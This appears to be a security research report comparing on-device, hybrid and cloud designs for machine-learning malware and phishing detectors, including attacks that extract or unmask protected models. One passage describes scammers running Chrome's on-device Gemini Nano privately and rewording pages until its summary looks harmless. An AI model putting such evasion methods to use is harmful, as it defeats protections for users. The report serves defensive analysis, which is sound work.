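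The researchers then proposed a stronger disguise, in which one layer distorts its results and a later layer reverses the distortion. In a very simple version, the first layer would triple its outputs and the later one would divide by three. The final score would be the same, but anyone who copied the weights or the values passed between the two layers would get wrong numbers. They report that this adds almost nothing to the running time.

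This should help a developer who is worried about theft, but an attacker trying to bypass a detector doesn't need the original weights. If they can copy the whole disguised calculation, including the step that reverses the distortion, the copy will score every input the same as the original, so the same small changes to a harmful file will fool both. An attacker who can't copy it can still run it, as outsiders did with Apple's replacement for NeuralHash.

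### Compiling the model to machine code

A vendor can also avoid shipping a separate model file by using a deep learning compiler, which turns the network into a program. Each layer becomes a function in machine code, and the weights become data that the functions use. This protects the model, but vendors mostly do it for speed, which few other protections improve.

Reading machine code used to require an expert or software trained on examples from the particular compiler. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model for much of this work. The model reads each function's code and identifies the standard operation it performs, while other software runs the program and records the weights. The method identified 99.22% of the operations in programs from one compiler and 97.62% in those from another. Li's team also retested an earlier tool that used a classifier trained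 separately for each compiler version, and found that it did poorly on versions it hadn't been trained for.

The researchers tested 96 compiled programs made from 12 common networks. After correcting some errors, they recovered nearly identical copies of all 88 that used full-precision weights. The other eight stored their weights as small whole numbers, and the recovered copies were only similar, with an average accuracy of 72%. Rounding the weights therefore gives some protection when a vendor combines it with compilation, but eight programs are a small sample, and a rough copy may still be good enough for a bypass.

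These were well-known networks that the researchers had compiled with standard tools. A commercial detector with an unusual design and deliberately confusing code would be harder to reverse-engineer. But language models have become much better at programming since 2025, so vendors can rely less and less on the tedium of reverse engineering to protect their models.

### Running the model in protected hardware

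Many processors, including those with Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, have a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory even the operating system can't read. If the whole model runs there, the device's owner sees only its output, which the vendor can limit to a label without a score. Zhang and colleagues found that all 24 popular Android apps they checked showed only the label, so most customers would lose nothing if the score were hidden.

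The main drawback of running a model in these protected areas is the slowdown, which Zhang's team puts at up to 50 times. That would turn a delay of 10 milliseconds into half a second. The areas have little memory and usually can't use the graphics processor, which more than half of the apps in Sun's survey relied on. The slowdown should be smaller for a modest antivirus model. Cylance's had fewer than two million weights, which an ordinary processor can handle easily, though the code that extracts the features would need protection as well.

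To avoid the slowdown, many researchers have proposed keeping only the sensitive part of the model in the protected area and running the rest on the graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues tested five such designs, which protected different parts of the network. They compared the accuracy of a stolen copy with that of a copy made when the whole model was protected. The stolen copy was 4.24 times as accurate with no protection and 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate with the five designs, so the designs prevented very little of the theft.

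The splits fail because few developers train a network from scratch. They usually take a public model and adjust it with their own data, which changes weights throughout the network. An attacker can fill in the hidden part from the public model and correct it with a small number of queries. Zhang's team proposed splitting the model before training instead of after. Their design, TEESlice, leaves the public model unchanged, trains small private additions to it, and puts all the additions in the protected area. It matched the security of protecting the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier splits and no loss of accuracy.

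They tested TEESlice against model theft and against attempts to find out what data the developer had used, but an attacker may be able to bypass a detector without doing either. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, studied 53 Android apps whose models their developers had adapted from public ones. They identified the public model behind each app, trained a substitute from it, and fooled 38 of the apps (71.7%) with images prepared on the substitute. TEESlice leaves the public part of the model exposed, so a detector built this way might keep its private weights secret and still be fairly easy to fool.

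#### Disguising the weights outside the protected area

Newer designs send all of the heavy calculation to the graphics processor but disguise the weights first. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show why this is difficult. Suppose a layer has to multiply its input X by a table of weights W. The protected area hides W by adding a mask R, and the graphics processor multiplies X by the sum. The protected area then removes the effect of the mask:

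XW = X(W + R) − XR

If every number in R is random, the weights are well hidden, but calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so masking saves the protected area no work. The mask therefore needs a simple structure. For example, each of its columns can be a multiple of the same column. With a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the protected area then needs about 2,000 multiplications for each row of input instead of a million. However, an attacker can exploit the same structure.

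Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, describe several early designs that only shuffled the columns of W and multiplied each by a secret number. Multiplying a column by a number changes its length but not its direction. For instance, the column (3, 4) might become (6, 8), which points the same way. Since an adjusted model stays close to the public one, an attacker could match the disguised columns to the public ones by direction and undo the shuffling.

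The 2025 paper that described that attack also proposed a fix, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret column to each of the others and so changes their directions. Its designers argued that undoing this was as hard as learning with errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography rests. Liu's team found that the designers had only rewritten their own problem to look like learning with errors, when they needed to show that anyone who could solve their problem could also solve learning with errors.

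The repair also failed in practice. All the masks pointed in one direction, so Liu and colleagues could estimate that direction and remove it from every column, after which the old matching worked again. They recovered at least 99.92% of the shuffled positions without querying the model. Their copies of three classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. They also tried masks with more directions on one of the models. With 512 directions, the copy agreed with the original only 48% of the time, but the protected area had to do more computation, and the attack still recovered nearly all of the shuffled positions.

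Other designs have also been broken. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that recovers all the weights from a type of split that saves time by reusing a fixed set of random masks. The attack by Zhou, Li and colleagues works on several published schemes, including ArrowCloak. They propose two further kinds of disguise, which on average left the attacker with a copy only as good as one made from queries alone. But they tested these only against their existing attack, without adapting it to the new disguises, and they don't claim that the result is secure in general.

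Most of these attacks start from a public model that resembles the protected one. Such a model may well exist for image and text detectors. There probably isn't one for an antivirus network trained from scratch on a vendor's own features, so a split might protect that network better.

Protecting the whole model avoids the problems of splitting it, but some attacks could still reveal its design. Huang and colleagues' survey lists attacks that infer a network's structure from a phone's power use or from traces in the processor's cache. Zhang's team left these attacks out of its tests. Even if the protection were flawless, attackers could still run the detector on their own machines and see its verdicts, which was all that Yang and colleagues needed to bypass antivirus products. Protected hardware could perhaps count the scans and slow them down, but an antivirus program must be able to check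 hundreds of thousands of harmless files in a row.

### Outlasting the next update

A vendor might accept that attackers will eventually get past any encryption or obfuscation, and aim only for it to last until the next release. If a model stays in use for T days and an attacker needs d days to find a bypass, the bypass works for the remaining T − d days. If the vendor releases a new model every 14 days and the attacker needs 7 days, customers are exposed half the time. If the attacker needs more than 14 days, the vendor replaces the model before the bypass is ready.

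The weakness of this plan is that d shrinks after the first extraction. That extraction is slow because the attacker has to learn how the product stores and loads its model. Retraining changes the weights but usually not how they are stored and loaded, so the attacker can use the same tools on the next release. If the second extraction takes one day, customers are exposed for 13 days out of 14. To keep d large, the vendor would have to substantially change how it hides the model in each release, which takes programming work beyond retraining.

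Changing the masks without changing the weights can even help the attacker. Some of the split designs choose new secret numbers to mask the weights every few rounds, so that nobody can study one set of masks for long. But the weights stay the same, so each change gives the attacker another view of them, and an attack by Zhou, Li and colleagues combines these views to separate the weights from the masks. A vendor using this kind of masking should therefore change the model whenever the masks change.

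The evidence on whether a bypass survives a new model is mixed. Guyomard and colleagues note that altered images may stop working when the model changes, but the 2016 method for evading Chrome's phishing classifier and Yang and colleagues' copies of antivirus products both kept working after the vendors' updates. An update may stop a particular altered file from working but do little against the method that produced it, and a criminal who has automated that method can make a new file with little effort.

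The defence can work, but only if the attacker is slow every time and different inputs fool each model. None of the cases examined so far clearly meets both conditions. The defence is more promising against occasional attackers, who would have to start again after each release, than against someone who studies one product for months.

Frequent updates also create work for the vendor, which has to check each new model for false alarms before releasing it. Delivering them is less of an obstacle. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that included the software for running a model but no model, so the apps presumably downloaded one later, as Chrome does.

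### Different models for different customers

Extracting one model often exposes many users. The 18 models that Sun's team extracted appeared in 347 apps, because app developers buy from the same few suppliers. Every Android phone with SafetyCore has the same model, according to Guyomard and colleagues.

*Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) found that about 80% of 267 models from Android apps had the same parameters as at least one other. Of these, 182 were copies of models that Google supplies to developers. Without them, the share falls to 31 of 85, or about 36%.

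A vendor could instead give each group of customers a different model. With ten versions, a bypass that worked on only one would affect a tenth of the customers. Someone sending out phishing pages might accept that, but an intruder with a single target would first have to find out which version the target had.

The benefit depends on the models having different weaknesses, which different weights don't guarantee. In the same study, attackers who knew which public model an app's developer had started from did more than three times as well as those who didn't, even though the developer had since adjusted the weights. Detectors from different companies can also share weaknesses, as Lei and colleagues found when they tried pages prepared against Chrome's classifier on Bitdefender. Ten models that one vendor trained on the same data with the same features would probably have more in common than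 those two detectors.

The vendor might have to give the versions different features to make them differ in a useful way. It would then have ten detectors to test and maintain, and a file that one customer's copy blocked might pass on another's, which would make false alarms harder to investigate. Obfuscating the same model differently for each customer would take much less work, but it wouldn't limit the damage, because an attacker who had extracted one copy would know how all of them scored a file.

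## Scoring in the cloud and its costs in delay, offline cover and privacy

A vendor that keeps its model on its own servers has no shipped copy to encrypt or disguise. Attackers can't read the parameters, and they can't test a file without sending something to the vendor.

Even with scoring in the cloud, the attacker still learns the verdict, because the product has to either block the file or let it run. If the device extracts the features, the attacker can also read the extraction code. Kaspersky's researchers needed little more than features and verdicts to build surrogate models and use them to fool their own network.

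A local fallback can undo much of the benefit of scoring in the cloud. Cylance's successor, for example, keeps a second copy of the model on each computer, where an attacker can study it. A vendor that wants to keep its cloud model secret has to ship a different, usually weaker model for offline use. Microsoft does this in its antivirus program, Defender.

### Defender's light and heavy models

The Emotet outbreak of February 2018 shows how the parts worked together. A new version of Emotet, a family of malware that steals banking details, tried to attack more than a thousand computers within half an hour. According to Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018), Defender first ran the file in an emulator, a simulated computer inside the antivirus program, and recorded the sequence of instructions. A small model of 20 decision trees on the customer's machine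 rated that sequence as probably malicious.

The program then sent the cloud a description of the file, including its size, its behaviour in the emulator, how random its bytes looked and hashes of some of its parts. About 30 larger models analysed the description in parallel. At least nine classified the file as malware, and the server told the customer's computer to block it, all in a fraction of a second. Defender also uploaded the file itself less than a minute after first encountering it, and deep neural networks at Microsoft identified its malware family.

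The cloud models were far too big for most customers' computers. In their 2018 talk, Parikh and colleagues listed models with about 500 to more than 16 million features and reported about 2.3 billion queries a day. They combined the models' scores into one verdict by stacking, in which a further model takes those scores as its features. In the logistic version, this further model is a logistic regression, like Chrome's older phishing classifier, with one weight for each score.

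Training sets the weights, so the combined model can give more weight to the more reliable detectors. In one example from the talk, three models scored a file at 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, which suggested that it was clean. A fourth, built on features that Microsoft's researchers had chosen by hand, scored it at 0.99. The plain average is 0.30, which would probably have let the file through. Three stacked models scored it at 0.27, 0.84 and 0.91, and the 0.91 was high enough to count as malware.

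Stacking should also make it harder to evade the system by fooling one model. When Parikh's team added ten classifiers that gave random answers, the share of malware detected fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. They also report that the system withstood an attack on one of its real classifiers. Neither test covers a change that lowers several models' scores at once, which might work better. But such a change is much harder to find if the attacker can't inspect the models, so Liang and colleagues' objection to combining detectors is weaker when most of them are on a server.

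As of July 2025, Microsoft described the same split between device and cloud, with more layers. Light models on the device, specialised by file type, classify files within milliseconds. The device also scans memory, emulates files and monitors what programs do. The cloud has models that analyse descriptions of files, deep networks that process whole files, and models that analyse how a file behaves when Microsoft runs it in an isolated test environment. For scripts, a model on the device is paired with one in the cloud.

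A file that gets past the local model may still be checked in the cloud. With Chrome's older phishing classifier, a page that passed on the device usually wasn't sent on for further checks. But according to Microsoft, when Defender can't reach a clear verdict locally, it may query the cloud because of a file's behaviour or the mark that Windows puts on files from the internet. Even if an attacker has privately refined a file until it passes the local models, the first customer's computer to receive it may send a description of it to 30 models that the attacker has never seen.

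Some of the cloud models are also monotonic. Microsoft explains that in a monotonic model, adding features to a file can only increase its malicious score. For a linear detector, this means that no weight can be negative. The game text that got malware past Cylance's product would have left the file's score unchanged or raised it in a monotonic model. When Microsoft described these models, it had three in use, and one of them was blocking malware that nothing else had caught on about 200,000 devices a month.

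This defence doesn't depend on secrecy. Someone with every weight of a monotonic model would gain nothing by adding harmless material, although they could look for suspicious features to remove. A vendor could ship such a model to its customers and keep the same protection, which supports the flaw view. The drawback is that the model can't lower a file's score for signs that it is harmless, such as a trusted publisher's signature. Other parts of the product have to supply that evidence, or false alarms will increase.

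### How long the device waits

Defender's cloud often classifies a file from its description within milliseconds, according to Microsoft, and the deep networks that analyse whole files return a result within seconds. If the result is delayed, Defender blocks the file from running for up to 10 seconds by default. Administrators can extend this by up to 50 seconds, according to Microsoft's instructions as of April 2026. A US defence department security guide, reproduced in Tenable's *WNDF-AV-000058*, tells administrators to use the full 60 seconds.

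If the time runs out without a verdict, Defender lets the file run. A harmful file that takes the server longer than that to analyse will therefore run, though the parts of Defender that watch running programs may still stop it. Defender can also check a file asynchronously, opening it while the cloud is still analysing it.

Ten seconds is less than 2% of ten minutes, Google's upper limit for the average malicious site's life, and 60 seconds is 10%. These proportions matter little if a product holds a page until the server answers, because it then protects the user however new the page is. A short life is mainly a problem for lists. Until 2024, Chrome by default compared addresses with a list on the device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes (Google, 2024). If Google found a scam site the moment it went up and the site lasted exactly ten minutes, the chance that a given user's list would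 update in that time would be between one in six and one in three. Pourmohamad and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before blocklists include it.

A browser can't hold every page for ten seconds, though, because people open pages constantly and would switch the check off or change browsers. Chrome therefore keeps recent results in the device's memory, so it can often skip the request. If requests to the server keep failing, Chrome goes back to the local list for a while. Google also planned to let pages load during the check, and its *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2024) list this asynchronous check among the changes in Chrome 131. A slow answer then doesn't delay the page, but a victim might start typing a password before the warning appears.

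Running the model locally takes time too. In *PhishLang*, a February 2026 security conference paper, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh compared nine language models for detecting phishing inside the browser. They chose MobileBERT, which took 0.39 seconds per page and used 74 megabytes of memory. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, was slightly more accurate (97% against 96%) but took about 34 seconds and used nearly 5 gigabytes. Many users would get a faster answer from a server for a model of that size.

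*PhishLang* is also the best recent evidence that a phishing detector can work without a server. It ran entirely on the device as a browser extension and caught 91.4% of new phishing pages, more than twice as many as the next-best tool. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that Chrome's older classifier caught only 14%, although they tested it on different pages. Although PhishLang's developers published all of its code, the model withstood most of the 16 kinds of disguise tested. The developers then fixed the weaknesses that the remaining kinds had exposed.

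The difficulty with detecting phishing on the device alone is false alarms. In the test that led the researchers to choose MobileBERT, about one in 20 of the pages it flagged was harmless. Almost half of the pages in the collection were phishing, so this implies a false positive rate of roughly 4%. If one page in a thousand were phishing, a detector with that rate would give about 45 false warnings for every true one. The finished extension may do better, but a browser that also checks flagged pages with a server can remove many of these errors.

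### What a disconnected computer loses

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) reports how well 20 home antivirus products detected malware with and without an internet connection. In March 2026, the Austrian testing organisation scanned 10,000 malicious files in both conditions. It then reconnected the computers and ran every file that a product had missed, so that the product could still stop the file based on its behaviour. The protection rate includes all files stopped at any stage.

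| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Gap (percentage points) | Protection rate, online | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0 | 99.94% | 4 |
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% | 0.3 | 99.93% | 16 |
| Avast | 96.3% | 98.7% | 2.4 | 99.97% | 9 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 5.7 | 99.97% | 2 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 7.8 | 99.09% | 8 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 8.9 | 99.93% | 3 |
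| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 13.1 | 99.97% | 14 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 32.1 | 99.17% | 54 |

AV-Comparatives gives one detection figure each for Bitdefender and four other products, rather than separate offline and online figures. Its averages for all 20 products (91.2% offline and 96.8% online) can be reproduced only by using that figure for both. Three of the four other products license Bitdefender's engine.

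Microsoft's scans missed about 1,080 of the 10,000 files offline and 190 online, nearly six times as many without a connection. McAfee's missed about 17 times as many offline as online. A connection made no difference to Bitdefender's scans, and the product protected almost as well as the best in the test. A vendor can evidently put enough on the device to recognise most common malware.

AV-Comparatives ran the undetected files only with the cloud available, so its results don't measure the total protection of a disconnected computer. Microsoft's 99.93% applies to connected computers. Offline, the figure would be 89.2% plus whatever Defender's local behaviour monitoring caught. In a separate certification for industrial computers that never connect to the internet, most recently run in January 2026, AV-Comparatives tests whether products can stop attacks offline.

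The table probably understates how much detection can fall without the cloud. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting files at the start of February and began testing in March with fully updated products, so vendors had about a month to add the files to their local lists. A computer that had been offline for weeks would have older lists, and newly released malware would not be on any list.

The test also can't isolate the effect of moving a model to a server. A product's cloud may supply lists of known files or a program's reputation as well as a model's scores, and AV-Comparatives measured all of these together. No one had altered the files to get past a particular product, either. A wide gap therefore shows that a product depends heavily on its cloud, but it doesn't show that the cloud would resist an attacker better.

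Losing the connection can also cause more false alarms. AV-Comparatives notes that a product can't look up harmless files in the cloud when it is offline, and that some products scan more aggressively offline and so even catch a few threats they miss online. It advises vendors whose products rely heavily on the cloud to warn users when the connection fails. A computer can be online but unable to reach the vendor's service, and its owner may not know that the protection is weaker.

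### What the server learns

A server can score a file only from the data it receives, and Defender sends a lot. The description of a file can include its hashes, size and publisher, the address it came from, the program that opened it, the internet addresses it contacted, and the computer's language setting and location. Microsoft says this information contains no personal data and that it hashes details such as file names. The first claim is questionable, since an internet address or a location can help identify someone. Hashing a file name also gives limited protection, because likely names are as easy to guess as Chrome's hashed features were.

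If the description isn't enough, Defender can upload the whole file. By default, it automatically uploads file types that seldom contain personal information, such as programs, and asks the user before sending others. Microsoft recommends uploading everything, because many break-ins start with phishing. The default setting doesn't send macros in Word documents, which attackers often use. A customer can turn off uploads, but then loses the feature that holds an unknown file until Microsoft has analysed it. Turning off the cloud entirely leaves only the models and rules on the device.

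Chrome offers a similar choice. In Enhanced Protection, the browser checks uncommon addresses with Google in real time and sends a small sample of pages and suspicious downloads, according to the description Educated Guesswork quotes. Google claims that users of this mode are twice as safe from phishing and other scams as users of Standard Protection. It doesn't say how it measured this, and people who choose the stricter mode may also be more careful. But some improvement is likely, because Google's models get more data.

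### Google's relay for checking addresses

Since 2024, Chrome has also checked addresses in real time for users of Standard Protection, and Google designed the check so that it wouldn't learn who was visiting what. The design depends on a relay, a server between the browser and Google, which the cloud company Fastly operates. Google explains the role of the relay, and Chipp.in and 9to5Google add details of the hashing and of the reply:

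1. Chrome looks for the address in the results stored in the device's memory. It goes on only if it finds no answer there.
2. Chrome computes a 32-byte hash of the address and cuts it to four bytes, called a prefix.
3. Chrome encrypts the prefix with a public key from Safe Browsing and sends it to the relay.
4. The relay can't decrypt the prefix. It removes the user's internet address and other identifying details, then forwards the encrypted prefix to Google among requests from many other people.
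5. Google's server decrypts the prefix and returns the full hash of every unsafe address whose hash begins with it.
6. Chrome compares these with the full hash of the page's address and shows a warning if one matches.

Fastly can see who sent a request but can't read its contents, and Google receives the prefix without learning who sent it. The companies could link the sender to the prefix only by working together, so the user has to trust them not to.

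The short prefix also adds some protection. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, so if there were 430 billion web addresses, about 100 of them would share each prefix. This protection is limited because Google could guess that a request concerned the most popular of the 100 and would often be right. The relay makes such a guess fairly harmless, because Google can't connect it to a person or to that person's other requests.

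SC Media's *More robust Google Chrome Safe Browsing protections introduced* reports a forecast, made at launch, that the change would stop 25% more phishing attempts. A gain of that size is plausible given how many sites disappear before a local list can include them, but the check covers only sites that Google has confirmed as unsafe. A site that has hidden its real content from Google's crawlers, or that nobody has visited yet, won't be on the server's list either.

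The relay is enough for address checks because a prefix reveals very little by itself. The same method would be much less private for a detector that judges a page's content. Removing the sender's internet address doesn't help if the text contains the user's name, as the text of email and bank pages usually does.

Anonymity also makes attackers harder to notice, because Google can't tell whether a thousand requests came from a thousand people or from one phisher. This does little harm when the server only looks up addresses in a list, since a phisher learns only whether Google has found the site. But if a vendor put a scoring model behind a relay, it could no longer link one attacker's queries, and being able to link them is one of the main reasons to score in the cloud.

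### Scoring encrypted features

Homomorphic encryption could in principle hide the content as well, because the server would calculate on numbers that it can't read. A scheme that the cryptographer Pascal Paillier published in 1999 is enough for a linear detector. Without the key, a server can combine an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 5 into an encrypted 8, and it can multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one. Writing E(x) for the encryption of x, the server can therefore turn

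E(x₁), E(x₂), …, E(x_d)

into

E(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d)

where b and the weights are its own. The device sends encrypted features, the server returns one encrypted score, and the device decrypts it. The server never sees the features, and the device never sees the weights. With the invented 20-feature detector, the device would send 20 encrypted ones and zeros for the harmful file and decrypt a score of 20.

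But only the device has the key, so its owner receives the exact score. An attacker could then find every weight of the invented detector with 21 queries, as before. To return only a verdict, the server would have to compare the encrypted score with the threshold, which takes more than addition. Decision trees need comparisons at every branch, and neural networks need them in most of their layers. Fully homomorphic schemes can do such calculations, but much more slowly.

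Even the simple version uses a lot of data. With a 2,048-bit key, each encrypted number in Paillier's scheme takes 512 bytes. The 2,568 features that Joyce and colleagues use for a Windows program would come to about 1.3 megabytes, compared with about 10 kilobytes unencrypted. Defender's cloud received 2.3 billion queries a day in 2018, which at this size would total about 3 petabytes a day. A model with 16 million features would need about 8 gigabytes for every file, because the device would have to encrypt even the zeros to keep the server from seeing which features the file had. Newer schemes can reduce the size by packing many numbers together, but they still need far more computation than an ordinary model.

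More efficient encryption would not resolve the more basic conflict between keeping queries private and detecting attacks. A vendor that can't read the queries sent to its server can't detect that someone is submitting slight variations of one file. It also can't see the verdicts, so it can't penalise an account whose files keep getting blocked. In the terms that Debenedetti and colleagues use, a flagged query would be no worse for the attacker than any other. The vendor could still count queries and charge for them, but it would lose most of the benefit of making attackers use its server, and it would collect no samples of new malware.

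Apple's vouchers came closer to a workable compromise, because the phone couldn't read the result and Apple could read matches only from accounts that had passed a threshold. But that system compared photos with a fixed database and, unlike an antivirus program, didn't have to give the user an immediate result.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Chrome's current scam detection neither uploads the page nor leaves the decision to the device. Bawa and colleagues describe how it works on desktop computers. The check starts when a page does something typical of technical support scams, in which a page falsely claims the computer has a virus and urges the visitor to pay for help. One trigger is a request to take control of the keyboard, which can make the page hard to leave. Chrome then gives the page's contents to the on-device model, Gemini Nano.

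According to Google's release notes for administrators, Chrome has used the model since version 134 to extract the brand that a page names and a summary of the page's intent. Chrome sends both to Safe Browsing, which combines them with what Google knows about the site and decides whether the browser should show a warning. For example, the model might extract Microsoft as the brand and getting visitors to phone about an infection as the intent. If the address doesn't belong to Microsoft and the site is an hour old, the combined evidence justifies a warning better than the model's output or Google's data about the site would alone.

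Google has since extended the approach to Android phones. Its *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a version in which the device detects a possible scam from the page's appearance and the server again gives the final verdict. Google also planned to cover fake antivirus sites and pages that impersonate brands.

Chrome sends much less data than it would if it uploaded the page. Google receives a brand and a short summary, and it also has to know which site it is judging. Users outside Enhanced Protection send none of these signals, but they benefit after Google adds a site to its blocklist. The real-time address check makes that benefit greater than it would have been before 2024, because one user's report can protect others while the site is still up.

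The model itself remains exposed. *Chrome's AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* reports that Gemini Nano's weights are in a 4-gigabyte file in Chrome's folders. A scammer can run the model on draft pages without Google's knowledge and reword the pages until the summary sounds harmless. A scammer can also keep the model from running on a page at all by leaving out whatever triggers the check.

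But a harmless summary doesn't guarantee a harmless verdict, because the server also uses information that the scammer can't rewrite so easily, such as the site's history. The scammer can test the on-device model in private but doesn't know how much each piece of evidence counts towards the server's verdict. To find out, they would have to open the page in a browser with Enhanced Protection, which would report the site to Google.

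Keeping the model on the device also has drawbacks for users who will never meet a scam. It takes up 4 gigabytes of storage and uses data to download, and Chrome has to limit how often it runs so that it doesn't slow down the computer. In 2026 Google began letting users of a test version of Chrome turn the model off, according to TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model*. Doing so would remove the model from the computer but leave the user with less protection against scams.

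### The three designs compared

The table compares a detector that runs entirely on the device, a hybrid in which the device extracts features or signals and a server decides, and a cloud detector that scores whole files or pages.

| | On the device | Hybrid | In the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Attackers can read the parameters and features and test without limit in private. | Attackers can study the local model and the feature extraction in private, but full tests go through the server. | Attackers see only verdicts, and the vendor can observe every query unless a relay or encryption hides it. |
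| Delay | Milliseconds for Defender's light models; 0.39 seconds per page for *PhishLang*; about 34 seconds for a large language model. | Often milliseconds for Defender's cloud to judge a description. | Seconds for Defender to judge a whole file; it waits 10 seconds by default and 60 at most. |
| Offline cover | Complete, but only as current as the last update. | Partial; Microsoft's scans detected 89.2% of files offline and 98.1% online. | None, unless the vendor also ships a local model and accepts its exposure. |
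| Privacy | Nothing has to leave the device. | The server receives a description of the file, or a page's brand and intent. | The server receives the file or the page's text. A relay can hide who sent it but not what it contains. |
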